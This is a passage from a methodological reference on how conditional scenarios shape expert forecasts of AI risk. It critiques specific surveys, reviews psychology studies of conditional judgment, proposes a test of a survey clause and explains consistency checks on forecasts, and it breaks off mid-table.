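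Saeri and colleagues report asking experts about harm, vulnerability, responsibility and their top concerns, but not about how likely business as usual or pragmatic mitigations were. The two scenarios also leave out other possibilities, such as governments repealing existing protections or adopting costly ones. So neither 21.5% nor 12% is the panel's forecast for the actual world. The abstract includes the condition when it reports that 18 risks passed 10%, but the conclusion omits it and states that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years.

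#### What the experts pictured

"Existing practices" is a vague baseline. The European Union's AI Act, already law when the survey began, gave regulators new powers from August 2026. The Congressional Budget Office would include such powers in a current-law baseline, but an expert asked to assume that practices continue could reasonably leave them out. The baseline is also unclear for companies, because many of them add safeguards whenever they release a stronger model. Continuing that practice would mean adopting additional mitigations, which the scenario rules out.

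Business as usual may have already ended. By June 2026 Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and on 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If either step counts as an additional mitigation, the condition failed less than a year into a five-year forecast, and nobody will be able to check the business-as-usual numbers against events.

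"Pragmatic mitigations" is vaguer still. Saeri and colleagues published some of the experts' written reasons, which describe very different policies. An expert rating dangerous capabilities listed controls on computing power, mandatory testing before deployment and incident reporting. Another, considering AI that pursues its own goals, thought that much of the benefit would come from slowing AI progress. For the loss of human agency, one expert pictured takedowns, labels showing where content came from, and screens offering users a choice. An expert on cyberattacks thought the pragmatic course was for all sides to acquire AI attack tools until they balanced one another. One participant objected to the term "cost-effective", saying that nuclear engineers don't cut costs on safety.

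Others disputed the condition instead of assuming it. One respondent rating false information wrote that there was "no realistic chance" that states would create the incentives needed, because false information keeps some governments in power. That is an opinion about whether mitigation will happen, but the survey asked what would follow if it did.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policy packages, which they say adds noise to the comparison. They deliberately kept the description short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would pull answers towards a number whose practical meaning even specialists wouldn't know. In a pilot, six experts took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures.

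The differences between the packages experts imagined may be more than noise. Random differences would largely cancel in the average, but experts seem to have imagined different packages for different risks. One assumed that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition" and so would hardly affect power centralisation, while the package for dangerous capabilities included sweeping controls. A policymaker who compares the drop of about ten points for dangerous capabilities with the seven points for power centralisation might conclude that the first problem is easier to fix, when the difference partly reflects stronger imagined policies. Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate how tractable a risk is from how much room its probability had to fall.

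A second baseline also caused confusion. An expert on AI systems that work worse for some groups of people asked whether to count all the harm a system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that keeps some patients from receiving transplants. Its harm looks smaller if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance won't cover.

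The experts gave higher estimates under business as usual than under mitigation for all 24 risks, but this doesn't show whether they treated each condition as evidence about the world or as a policy imposed on it. Five years of business as usual would suggest that nothing had frightened governments into acting, so treating it as evidence should lower the business-as-usual estimates. The higher estimates fit experts who imagined imposing each policy on the world as they see it. They also fit experts who treated the condition as evidence but doubt that danger has much influence on policy.

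### Slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used scenarios about the technology where the Delphi study used policies. Panellists forecast the chance that AI would bring about a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for slow progress, with AI still only an assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, with AI at least as good as the best humans. The median expert's answers were:

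| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. It also writes that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The qualifier "partially" is needed because the gap between 2% and 10% could arise even if speed had no effect.

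An expert might think that AI is either easy or hard to advance, without being sure which. If it is easy, she puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 11%, whether the breakthroughs come before or after 2030. If it is hard, she puts it at 1%. Rapid progress by 2030 would make her 90% sure that AI is easy, and slow progress would make her 90% sure that it is hard. Her forecast is therefore 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% given rapid progress, and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% given slow progress. These forecasts match the panel's two medians, even though she thinks that delaying AI until after 2030 would not reduce the risk.

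To call the gap the effect of faster progress, a reader needs some reason to think that the experts changed only the speed of progress and kept the rest of the world the same. The panellists' written reasons partly support this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress itself raises the risk, because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Their forecasts of other dangers also support it. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Given slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. A 2% AI risk then implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. Medians need not combine like this, but the experts seem to have changed the AI risk and left the risks from pandemics and nuclear war roughly the same.

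The cybercrime forecasts suggest that respondents did something else there. The panel predicted the losses that victims would report to the FBI in the same two scenarios. For 2031, the medians were $46 billion given slow progress and $70 billion given rapid progress. For 2026, they were $25 billion and $31 billion, a difference of nearly a quarter, even though five months of the year had already passed. Progress made between 2027 and 2030 cannot raise losses in 2026. Faster progress in the second half of 2026 might raise them somewhat, but the gap is easier to explain if panellists took "rapid progress by 2030" as evidence about how much crime AI is already enabling. They may also have felt that different scenarios called for different numbers.

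Experts expect much more risk in a world of rapid progress, but they didn't tell the Institute that slowing AI down until 2030 would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Rapid progress probably causes some of the eight-point gap, but the forecasts don't show how much.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, contains both types of condition. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%.

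The forecasters then considered what large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might become able to do. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Only the observational reading makes sense here, because a test score cannot cause an epidemic. It can only be evidence of what the models could help somebody do, and perhaps of how fast AI is moving in general.

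This condition came true far sooner than the participants expected. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but by April 2025 the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. An observational forecast is meant for this situation, and the experts' answers imply that their estimates should now be much closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%, unless they have learned something else since.

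The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial, run by the research group Active Site, of how access to LLMs affects people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found that LLMs improved performance fivefold, this would be associated with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. The trial would not cause that increase, but would be evidence of a danger that already existed.

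The Institute asked forecasters to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert's risk estimate rose to 1.25%. It then asked them to assume safeguards as well. AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). Governments in major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With these safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%, nearly back to the baseline.

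An expert can picture mandatory screening of DNA orders far more precisely than "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and two experts will probably picture the same thing. But as the Institute describes the question, the 1.25% forecast assumes only that AI has given people this ability, not that safeguards are missing. An expert may therefore have allowed for the chance that governments would respond by introducing screening anyway. If so, the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% understates what the safeguards would achieve compared with having none.

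The order of the conditions is also puzzling. If AI has already enabled half of all non-experts to make the virus, it is unclear what defences against jailbreaking are supposed to prevent. Some respondents may have assumed that the defences would remove this ability, and others that they would only stop new people from gaining it.

Researchers can also give experts a fixed baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the damage that attackers would do with little or no use of AI, then ask experts how each step of an attack would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark. The experts share a reference point because everyone can understand a world where attackers don't use AI, and anyone can check whether a model has reached the score. However, nobody expects the future to look like this baseline, so it can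 be used to measure what AI adds but not to predict what will happen if governments do nothing.

### Asking the same person both questions

In the Delphi study, the same experts rated both scenarios, and the Institute's forecasters also answered several versions of each question. An expert who is generally pessimistic will be pessimistic in both answers, so the difference between them reflects the scenarios rather than her temperament. Seeing both scenarios together also encourages her to keep everything else equal, which pushes her towards the interventional reading that policymakers usually want.

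However, when she sees "business as usual" next to "pragmatic mitigations", she can also tell that the researchers expect the second number to be lower. She may choose the first number carefully and then subtract a convenient amount to get the second. One Delphi participant noticed that ratings for overreliance on AI shifted by about five points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of this came from the habit of choosing round numbers such as 5% or 10%. Another participant gave the loss of human agency a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and exactly half that with mitigations. The Delphi procedure could also have reinforced these habits, because Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers in the later rounds.

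In a between-group design, researchers would randomly give half the experts the business-as-usual question and the other half the mitigations question. AI Impacts split its respondents this way to compare questions that fixed the year with questions that fixed the probability. Each expert would see only one question, so none could invent a difference to fit the contrast. If the gap for dangerous capabilities shrank from nine or ten points to three, most of the original gap would have come from presenting the questions side by side.

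Such a design needs many more people. About 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, and the 95% confidence interval around their mean of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. With 60 people in each group, the difference between the two means would have a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points, almost as large as the gap. The 34 raters for environmental harm would be far too few. Each group would also have to interpret a vague scenario without the other for comparison, and an expert who sees only "pragmatic mitigations" might imagine a more ambitious package than one who has just read about business as usual.

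Researchers could get some of both benefits by asking everyone both questions in random order. The first answers can be compared between groups, because each expert has seen only one scenario by then. The second answers show how much each expert's forecast changes after they see the other scenario.

Random assignment can show how much of a gap comes from the way researchers present the questions, but it cannot make the gap a measure of a policy's effect, because the researchers are not randomly assigning policies to governments. If everyone in two large, randomly chosen groups held the beliefs in the worked example and answered observationally, one group would report a 4.7% risk without regulation and the other a 6.7% risk with it, even though they all believed that regulation makes catastrophe less likely.

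## Testing whether people use the condition they are given

A forecast for a world without further regulation, or without disruption to science, is useful only if the respondents answered for that world. Stating the condition may fail to change their answers because they had already assumed it. It may also change their answers too much, because supposing that something is true makes it seem more likely, and that impression carries over into later answers.

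### When the condition changes nothing

People who predict when they will finish their own work tend to assume that nothing will go wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tested this with 78 undergraduates. Each student chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote an account of how they would complete it. The researchers randomly told some students to suppose that things went as well as possible, and others to suppose that things went as poorly as possible. The rest described how they would do the work, which the researchers called the realistic scenario.

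Each student then made two predictions. One was the date they would finish if events followed their account, which is a conditional forecast. The other was the date they would actually finish, which is an unconditional one. A few days after the deadline the researchers telephoned to ask what had happened. The averages, relative to the deadline, were:

| Account the student wrote | Forecast if the account came true | Forecast of what would actually happen | Actual result |
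|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1.43 days early | 1.06 days early | 0.32 days early |
| Best case | 2.37 days early | 1.51 days early | 0.50 days late |
| Worst case | 0.74 days late | 1.37 days early | 0.11 days early |

The realistic and best-case conditional forecasts did not differ significantly. That is weak evidence by itself, because the averages are almost a day apart and, with only about 26 people per group, a real difference could easily go undetected. The students' written accounts are stronger evidence. The worst-case accounts mentioned an average of 5.85 possible problems, the realistic accounts 0.48 and the best-case accounts 0.13, so at least half of the students in the realistic group must have mentioned none.

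The worst-case group did use its condition. These students expected to finish most of a day late if everything went badly. But when they predicted what would actually happen, they gave about the same answer as everyone else. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, though 15 of the 75 whom the researchers reached missed it.

In another experiment, students wrote one account, then imagined that events had not gone that way and wrote a second, and then a third. For the 92 students whose results the researchers could check, the average forecast was 1.84 days early under the first account and 0.94 under the third. They finished 0.98 days early, almost exactly as forecast under the third account. But their unconditional forecast was 1.79 days early, as if they had never written the third account. The order of the accounts did not explain this. When Newby-Clark and colleagues had a new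 group write the worst case before the best case, their predictions were no different from those of students who wrote nothing.

The clause "assuming nothing goes wrong" would probably have had no effect on these students' forecasts, because their unconditional forecasts already left out most of what could go wrong.

Psychologists call this habit the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people base a forecast on their plan for the task and pay little attention to how long similar tasks have taken them. In one study, they asked students when they would finish if they finished at their typical time, and had them write an account of how that could happen. This made the forecasts somewhat less optimistic, though remembering their past may have helped the students more than writing the account did.

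However, Buehler and colleagues also found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's, and in Newby-Clark and colleagues' last experiment, people took pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted somebody else's progress. This makes it harder to apply the results to expert surveys. An AI researcher who forecasts the progress of the whole field is partly predicting her own work and partly that of thousands of strangers. She is also looking decades ahead, while the students looked at most three weeks ahead.

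### When the condition takes over

Derek Koehler, one of the researchers behind the student experiments, had earlier reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possible event. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), he reports that they became more confident that it would happen. He argues that people temporarily assume the event happens and then ask how well it fits the evidence. While making this assumption, they picture the problem differently, look for different information, weigh the evidence in the event's favour and neglect the alternatives. On his account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, and answering a conditional question is such a task.

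In an early experiment, reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would earn a place in a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, so the effect can depend on which question people are asked.

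Explaining an event can make people think it is more likely, even when they know it is invented. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment from 1977 in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient was more likely to do it.

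Assuming a condition may make it seem more likely. This doesn't directly damage the conditional forecast, since the respondent is supposed to treat the condition as certain while she answers, but it can bias her answers to later questions. A survey that told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, as AI Impacts did, and later asked how likely HLMI was would probably get a higher answer than one that asked in the opposite order. Similarly, an expert who has answered a page of questions that assume science won't be disrupted may find a disruption harder to believe in. Karger and colleagues asked their economists for unconditional forecasts before forecasts under each scenario, which is the safer order.

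Asking about several scenarios may also help. Hirt and Markman found that people who explained two possible outcomes made less biased judgments than people who explained one, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. The effect depended on whether the alternative seemed plausible. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who had people write their own alternative scenarios generally found that confidence fell, while some who gave people finished scenarios found that it rose. This is a reason for caution, because AI surveys usually provide finished scenarios.

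Imagining a victory for Carter made it more believable, but imagining the worst case did not change the students' predictions. One reason is that students rated their worst-case accounts much less plausible than the others. Another is that they did not want to believe them, and Newby-Clark and colleagues found support for this too. Even plausible pessimistic accounts had no more influence than implausible ones. The strength of the instruction probably matters as well. Carroll's students spent time picturing an election result, while an expert may spend two seconds on a ten-word clause. If so, a single clause will rarely dominate the answers to a survey, but a long questionnaire built around one scenario might.

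### How people arrive at a conditional probability

People could estimate a conditional probability by following the textbook definition, P(A|C) = P(A and C) / P(C). They would judge how likely both things are, judge how likely the condition is, and divide. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) tested this at Princeton with sets of 20 coloured shapes. Each set flashed on a screen four times, for one second each time, and the shapes were rearranged between flashes so that nobody could count them. The student then answered one question, such as the probability that a randomly chosen shape was red, that it was a red square, or that it was a square assuming that it was red. The set came back later with a different question, and none of the 45 students seemed to notice the repetition.

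Another 45 students did the same task with one more question, about shapes that met the condition but not the event, such as red shapes that were not square. Their average answers were:

| True conditional probability | Students' direct answer | Probability of both, divided by probability of the condition | Probability of both, divided by the sum of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 65% | 45% |
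| 67% | 63% | 100% | 71% |
| 89% | 83% | 115% | 86% |

The direct answers were close to the truth. Dividing one answer by another gave figures that were far too high, some above 100%, mainly because students overestimated the combinations. Where 10% of the shapes were red squares, the average answer was 17%, although students judged the proportion of red shapes almost perfectly. The first experiment, without the extra question, gave similar results.

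The formula in the last column is mathematically the same as the textbook one, because the red squares and the red non-squares together make up all the red shapes. It fits the direct answers better because students overestimated some parts of the denominator as well, so the errors partly cancel.

In their third experiment, Zhao and colleagues used future events, which are closer to what experts face. They recruited 557 members of the public online and wrote 12 pairs of events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each person saw only one version of each pair. Across the 12 pairs, people on average gave the condition a 46% chance, the event and the condition together 43%, and the condition without the event 42%. The last two should add up to 46%, but they add up to 85%. When asked directly for the chance of the event given the condition,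 people answered 45% on average. The textbook formula gave 91%, and the formula that uses the two parts gave 50%.

A survey reader should therefore not calculate a conditional forecast by dividing one group's joint probability by its probability for the condition. The formula is correct, but people's answers are not coherent enough to use in it. Asking the conditional question directly is more accurate, at least for shapes on a screen. We don't know whether this is also true for Mars landings, because those 12 pairs had no known true probabilities.

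Zhao and colleagues also did not ask for the probability of the event alone in the Mars experiment, so their results cannot show whether the condition changed anyone's answer. On average, people gave almost the same probability for "A and C" (43%) as for "A, assuming C" (45%), though coherent answers would have put the joint probability near 21%. They may have judged how well the two events fit together and given that as the answer to both questions.

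A study of judgments about what would have happened supports the same conclusion. In *Anomalous Conditional Judgments and Ramsey's Thought Experiment*, Miyamoto, Lundell and Tu (1989) told 70 students about a couple who had considered a holiday in New York but went to the Rocky Mountains. The couple loved art museums and were lukewarm about opera. Students rated how true various statements seemed on a scale from 1 to 30. "If they had gone to New York, they would have attended the opera" got a median rating of 3. The statement that they would have visited museums and attended the opera got 11, although it can be true only if the first statement is also true. This is related to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination more likely than one of its parts.

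Frank Ramsey suggested that people evaluate an "if" by adding it to their beliefs, adjusting whatever else has to change, and checking whether the conclusion follows. If the students had done this, they would have pictured the same New York holiday for both statements and could not have rated the shorter one less true. Miyamoto and colleagues propose that people instead picture one world where the condition and the conclusion are both true, and another where only the condition is true, and compare how plausible the two seem. This comparison is close to the formula in the last column of the table, though the students rated truth, not probability.

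#### Dividing, striking out and counting

People who have no idea how the cases differ often just count them. Fox and Levav (2004) argue in *Partition–Edit–Count* that such people divide the possibilities into cases they treat as equally likely, remove the cases the condition rules out, and report the fraction of the remaining cases in which the event happens. The answer then depends on how they first divided the possibilities.

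They gave 129 business students at Duke University a puzzle about three cancer drugs, A, B and C. A laboratory has found that A is more effective than C, the US drug regulator is about to publish a comparison of all three, and the students must say how likely A is to be the best. The correct answer is 2/3. The laboratory's finding leaves three of the six possible rankings: ABC, ACB and BAC. A comes first in two of them. Many people answer 1/2 because they rule out C and see only A and B left, but beating C is also some evidence that A is a strong drug.

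Half the students read that the regulator would reveal the most effective drug. Of these, 10% gave the right answer and 64% said 1/2. The others read that the regulator would rank the drugs, a wording that makes the six orderings easier to think of. Of these, 23% were right and 53% said 1/2. The improvement in correct answers just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a puzzle about the sex of two children, however, rewording the question raised correct answers from 3% to 31%. All of these students had recently studied conditional probability.

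Some students appear to have ignored the condition. About one in nine answered 1/3 to the drug puzzle, which would be right if they hadn't been told the laboratory's finding. Fox and Levav used three puzzles of this type. In the versions that made the full list of cases easiest to see, 11%, 24% and 35% of students gave the answer you get by counting every case and ruling none out. Some may have reached that answer another way, but these are large shares for people whose only task was to use the information they were given.

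Counting also influences judgments about real events. The researchers told 71 business students that the Los Angeles Dodgers, with the better record, would play two baseball games at home against the New York Mets. Some students had to assume that the Dodgers would "win at least one game", and others that they would "not lose both". The two conditions mean the same thing, because baseball games do not end in draws. Students who assumed at least one win gave higher probabilities that the Dodgers would win both. In that group, 11% gave a probability from 25% up to 50%, compared with 35% of the other group.

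Survey conditions could have the same problem. "Assuming that science continues undisrupted" and "assuming that no war, pandemic or financial crisis interrupts research" describe nearly the same future, but only the longer version lists events to exclude. An expert who reads the shorter one has to think of them herself.

An expert may not think of any disruptions when she makes her forecast. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) argue in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people estimate probabilities by recalling or imagining a few instances. A separate question brings new instances to mind, which is one reason that answers don't add up. Suppose an expert thinks a disruption is 20% likely and pictures five futures. The chance that none of them contains a disruption is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and in that case the clause rules out none of the futures she pictured. This alone would not bias a large panel, because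 other experts would picture too many disruptions and the average would be about right. But if experts resemble the students with their assignments, they will leave out disruptions far more often than they would by chance.

### Whether conditional questions help

A condition can make a question easier by confining it to what the respondent knows, as in Granger Morgan's example of driving to the airport in normal traffic. The shapes experiment gives this some support, because students who had four seconds to look answered conditional questions about as well as one could hope. The students with assignments gave different forecasts for their best and worst cases, so people can respond to a condition when it makes them imagine something definite. Their forecasts for the less hopeful accounts were more accurate than their unconditional ones, and asking only for an unconditional forecast would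 have lost that information.

The drug puzzle, however, supports O'Hagan's warning that conditional judgments are hard, since most of the students got it wrong despite their training. The results conflict less than they seem to, because picking out the red shapes in a picture is simple, while working out what the laboratory's finding implies for a drug it did not test takes reasoning. "Assuming AI matches a top team of virologists" is more like the drug puzzle, because an expert has to work out what else would be different in a world where that had happened.

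"No major disruption" seems to be an easy condition to apply, since the expert only has to leave something out. It can also be easy because it doesn't change the forecast, for example when the expert never considers wars anyway.

### What this means for "assuming no disruption"

The imaginary expert from the start of this reference put the chance of machines doing every task by 2047 at 50% if science continued undisturbed and 42% accounting for disruption. But if she behaves like the students, she will forget about disruption unless somebody mentions it, so she will answer 50% whether or not the question includes the clause.

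The identical answers show that the forecaster's unconditional forecast is eight points too high, not that her conditional forecast applies to the actual world. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the clause is harmless and that readers can drop it. When the clause is included, readers at least know that the 50% leaves out disruption, whereas without it the same figure would appear to take everything into account.

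This also affects comparisons between surveys. If experts leave out disruption by default, including the clause in only one of two surveys explains little of the difference between their forecasts, though people naturally attribute some of it to the wording. Other features of the questions must account for the rest.

There is no direct evidence that AI experts do this. The planning studies suggest it, but they concern personal tasks, and people in them were more realistic about others. AI researchers also have more reason to think about disruption than a student has to think about a broken computer, because many work with chips that export controls affect and some have signed letters calling for a pause.

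### How to test the clause

AI Impacts could have tested this in 2023, but all 1,714 people who answered its question about HLMI read the clause about scientific activity. A test would need three versions of the question, assigned at random:

- The question with the clause, as AI Impacts worded it.
- The same question with the clause removed and nothing else changed.
- The same question with an instruction to allow for the chance that war, a pandemic, an economic crisis or government action interrupts research.

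Everyone would give the probability of HLMI by the same year, such as 2047, because probabilities for a fixed date are easier to compare than dates from a fitted curve. The likely patterns would mean different things:

| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same with and without the clause, lower with the instruction | Experts leave disruption out unless a question mentions it |
| Higher with the clause, equally low in the other two versions | Experts allow for disruption by default and use the clause to set it aside |
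| Same in all three | Experts skip the extra words, or think disruption is too unlikely or too mild to matter |

Naming particular disasters in the third version may make them seem more likely than they are, an effect known as unpacking, so answers to it could be too low. The researchers could check this by naming four disasters to half of the group given that version and none to the other half.

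The survey could separate the two explanations for identical answers by also asking everyone how likely a major disruption is, and how likely HLMI would be if one occurred. Someone whose main forecast was 50%, but who then gives disruption a 20% chance and HLMI a 10% chance if it occurs, plainly thinks that disruption matters, and must have left it out of the main forecast or missed the instruction. These questions should come last, on a page that doesn't let people go back to earlier answers, because asking about disruption first would remind everyone of it. Answering the HLMI question may still lower the estimates of disruption in the group that had just assumed there would be none. If that group gives lower estimates than the others, the assumption has carried over in the way Koehler describes.

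The number of respondents needed depends on the size of the effect. If experts' answers vary as widely as those in the Mars experiment, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 220 people for each of the three versions, or 660 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 42%. AI Impacts had more than twice that many respondents. Detecting a drop of three points would take about 1,570 people for each version, or more than 4,700 in all, which is more than any survey of AI researchers in this series has had so far.

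I suggest giving the same three versions to superforecasters. If people overlook trouble mainly in their own projects, removing the clause should lower superforecasters' answers more than AI researchers'. If removing it changes neither group's answers, but mentioning war and pandemics in the instruction lowers both, then outsiders leave out those events too.

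## Checking conditional answers against unconditional ones

A reader can sometimes check existing answers without running a new survey that gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, because the law of total probability relates a person's conditional forecasts to their unconditional one. An expert who ignored a condition, or answered for a scenario other than the one in the question, will often give inconsistent forecasts.

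The check requires each person to estimate how likely each condition is, make a forecast under each condition, and make a forecast with no condition. Few AI surveys have all three answers, and those by AI Impacts and by Saeri and colleagues lack estimates of how likely the conditions are. Karger and colleagues collected all three from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

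### The procedure

Take one respondent at a time.

1. Write down the probability she gives to each condition. The conditions must cover every possibility without overlapping, so these probabilities should add up to 100%.
2. Write down her forecast under each condition and her unconditional forecast, all for the same quantity and date.
3. Apply the range test. Her unconditional forecast must lie between her lowest and highest conditional forecasts.
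4. Apply the sum test. Multiply each conditional forecast by the probability of its condition, add the results, and compare the total with her unconditional forecast.

When the forecasts are probabilities, both tests are exact. If the survey didn't ask how likely the condition is, a reader can work out what the respondent would have to believe. The imaginary expert gives machines a 50% chance by 2047 without a disruption and a 10% chance with one. If she answered 48% unconditionally, she would have to believe that the chance of no disruption is (48 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 95%, and someone could ask her whether she does.

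Many surveys ask instead for the median of a quantity, such as economic growth. The range test still holds. Under every condition, there is at least a 50% chance that growth will be no higher than the highest conditional median. The unconditional chance is a weighted average of these chances, so it is also at least 50%, and the unconditional median can't be above the highest conditional median. The same reasoning in reverse shows that it can't be below the lowest one.

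The sum test is only approximate for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives slow AI progress a 40% chance, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 15%, and is nearly certain that growth would be 2%, 3% and 10% respectively. The weighted sum is 3.65%, but her median is 3%, because growth is 2% in 40 of 100 futures and 3% in the next 45. Her answers are coherent, yet the sum test would show a gap of 0.65 points, because the small chance of very high growth raises the average but hardly affects the median.

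The range test has the opposite weakness, because inconsistent answers can easily pass it. Someone who is 95% sure of slow progress, and who expects 2% growth in that case and 10% otherwise, would pass with an unconditional forecast of 9%, though their other answers imply 2.4%.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues used the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as LEAP's first wave. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely solves hard problems, and household robots load dishwashers more slowly than people do. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI can shorten years of research to months or days, and a single system can write a novel, adapt it into a film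 and negotiate the contracts for both. A capability counts only if AI can match a professional's reliability at no more than the professional's cost.

Respondents then imagined a panel of experts choosing, at the end of 2030, the scenario that best matched the world. They gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This wording avoids the flaw in the original LEAP question, which asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. It also makes the scenarios cover every outcome except a tie.

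The question may have biased respondents. Karger and colleagues told them that experts in the LEAP survey had, on average, predicted that 29.8% of the panel's votes would go to slow progress, 47.9% to moderate and 22.3% to rapid. A respondent looking for a starting point could easily have treated these vote shares as probabilities.

### The seven flags

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks, which they call flags, on each person's median forecasts.

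| Flag | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The unconditional forecast is very far from the weighted sum of the conditional ones |
| 2 | The unconditional forecast is outside the range of the conditional ones |
| 3 | The forecasts do not rise or fall steadily from slow to moderate to rapid progress |
| 4 | AI progress moves the outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of participants expect |
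| 5 | AI progress moves the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050 |
| 6 | The forecast is implausibly large or small, such as GDP growth below −2% or above 30% |
| 7 | Unemployment and the shares of workers in three sectors add up to more than 100% |

Flags 1, 2 and 7 check for arithmetic errors. The other four check for typing errors and unusual opinions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many reasonable forecasts would trigger a flag. For example, someone could coherently think that moderate progress would raise growth but rapid progress would cause a collapse.

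Flag 1, the sum test, is extremely lenient. A respondent triggers it only if the gap between her unconditional forecast and the weighted sum is more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would trigger it only if her conditional answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. The test could hardly flag anyone on the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, because someone who forecast 61% would need conditional answers that implied a rate above 366%. If the 5 in the formula is a misprint for 5%, the flag would be very strict, and a gap of more than an eighth of a point would trigger it for the 2.5% growth forecast.

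The researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers triggered a flag, explained the problem and invited them to revise. They told them that nobody had to change an answer that reflected their true beliefs, and they paid an extra $50 to people who spent substantial time reconsidering their answers. They didn't contact respondents from the public.

After the revisions, the researchers removed forecasts only for failing the range test (Flag 2). If a person's unconditional growth forecast for 2030 was outside her conditional range, they dropped all her growth forecasts for 2030 but kept her answers to other questions. The table gives the number of people whose answers remained. The percentages removed are based on the difference between these numbers and the full sample.

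| Group | Full sample | GDP growth, 2030 | Productivity growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 66 (4% removed) | 62 (10%) | 60 (13%) |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 (10%) | 43 (17%) | 49 (6%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) | 34 (11%) |
| Public | 401 | 295 (26%) | 234 (42%) | 258 (36%) |

About a quarter of the public gave an unconditional growth forecast that was impossible given their own conditional ones. The proportion was higher for total factor productivity (growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain), which few people think about.

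The public's rate describes their first answers, while the experts' rates describe what remained after an email had pointed out the problem, so these figures don't show that experts are six times as coherent as the public. Karger and colleagues do not report how many experts failed the range test before revising.

### Adding up the groups' answers

A reader with only the published averages can apply the sum test to a whole group, though the result needs careful interpretation. The economists' median forecasts for annual GDP growth in the five years to 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities for the three scenarios gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%, which matches their median unconditional forecast of 2.5% to within rounding.

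The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Group | 2030: weighted sum | 2030: stated forecast | 2050: weighted sum | 2050: stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
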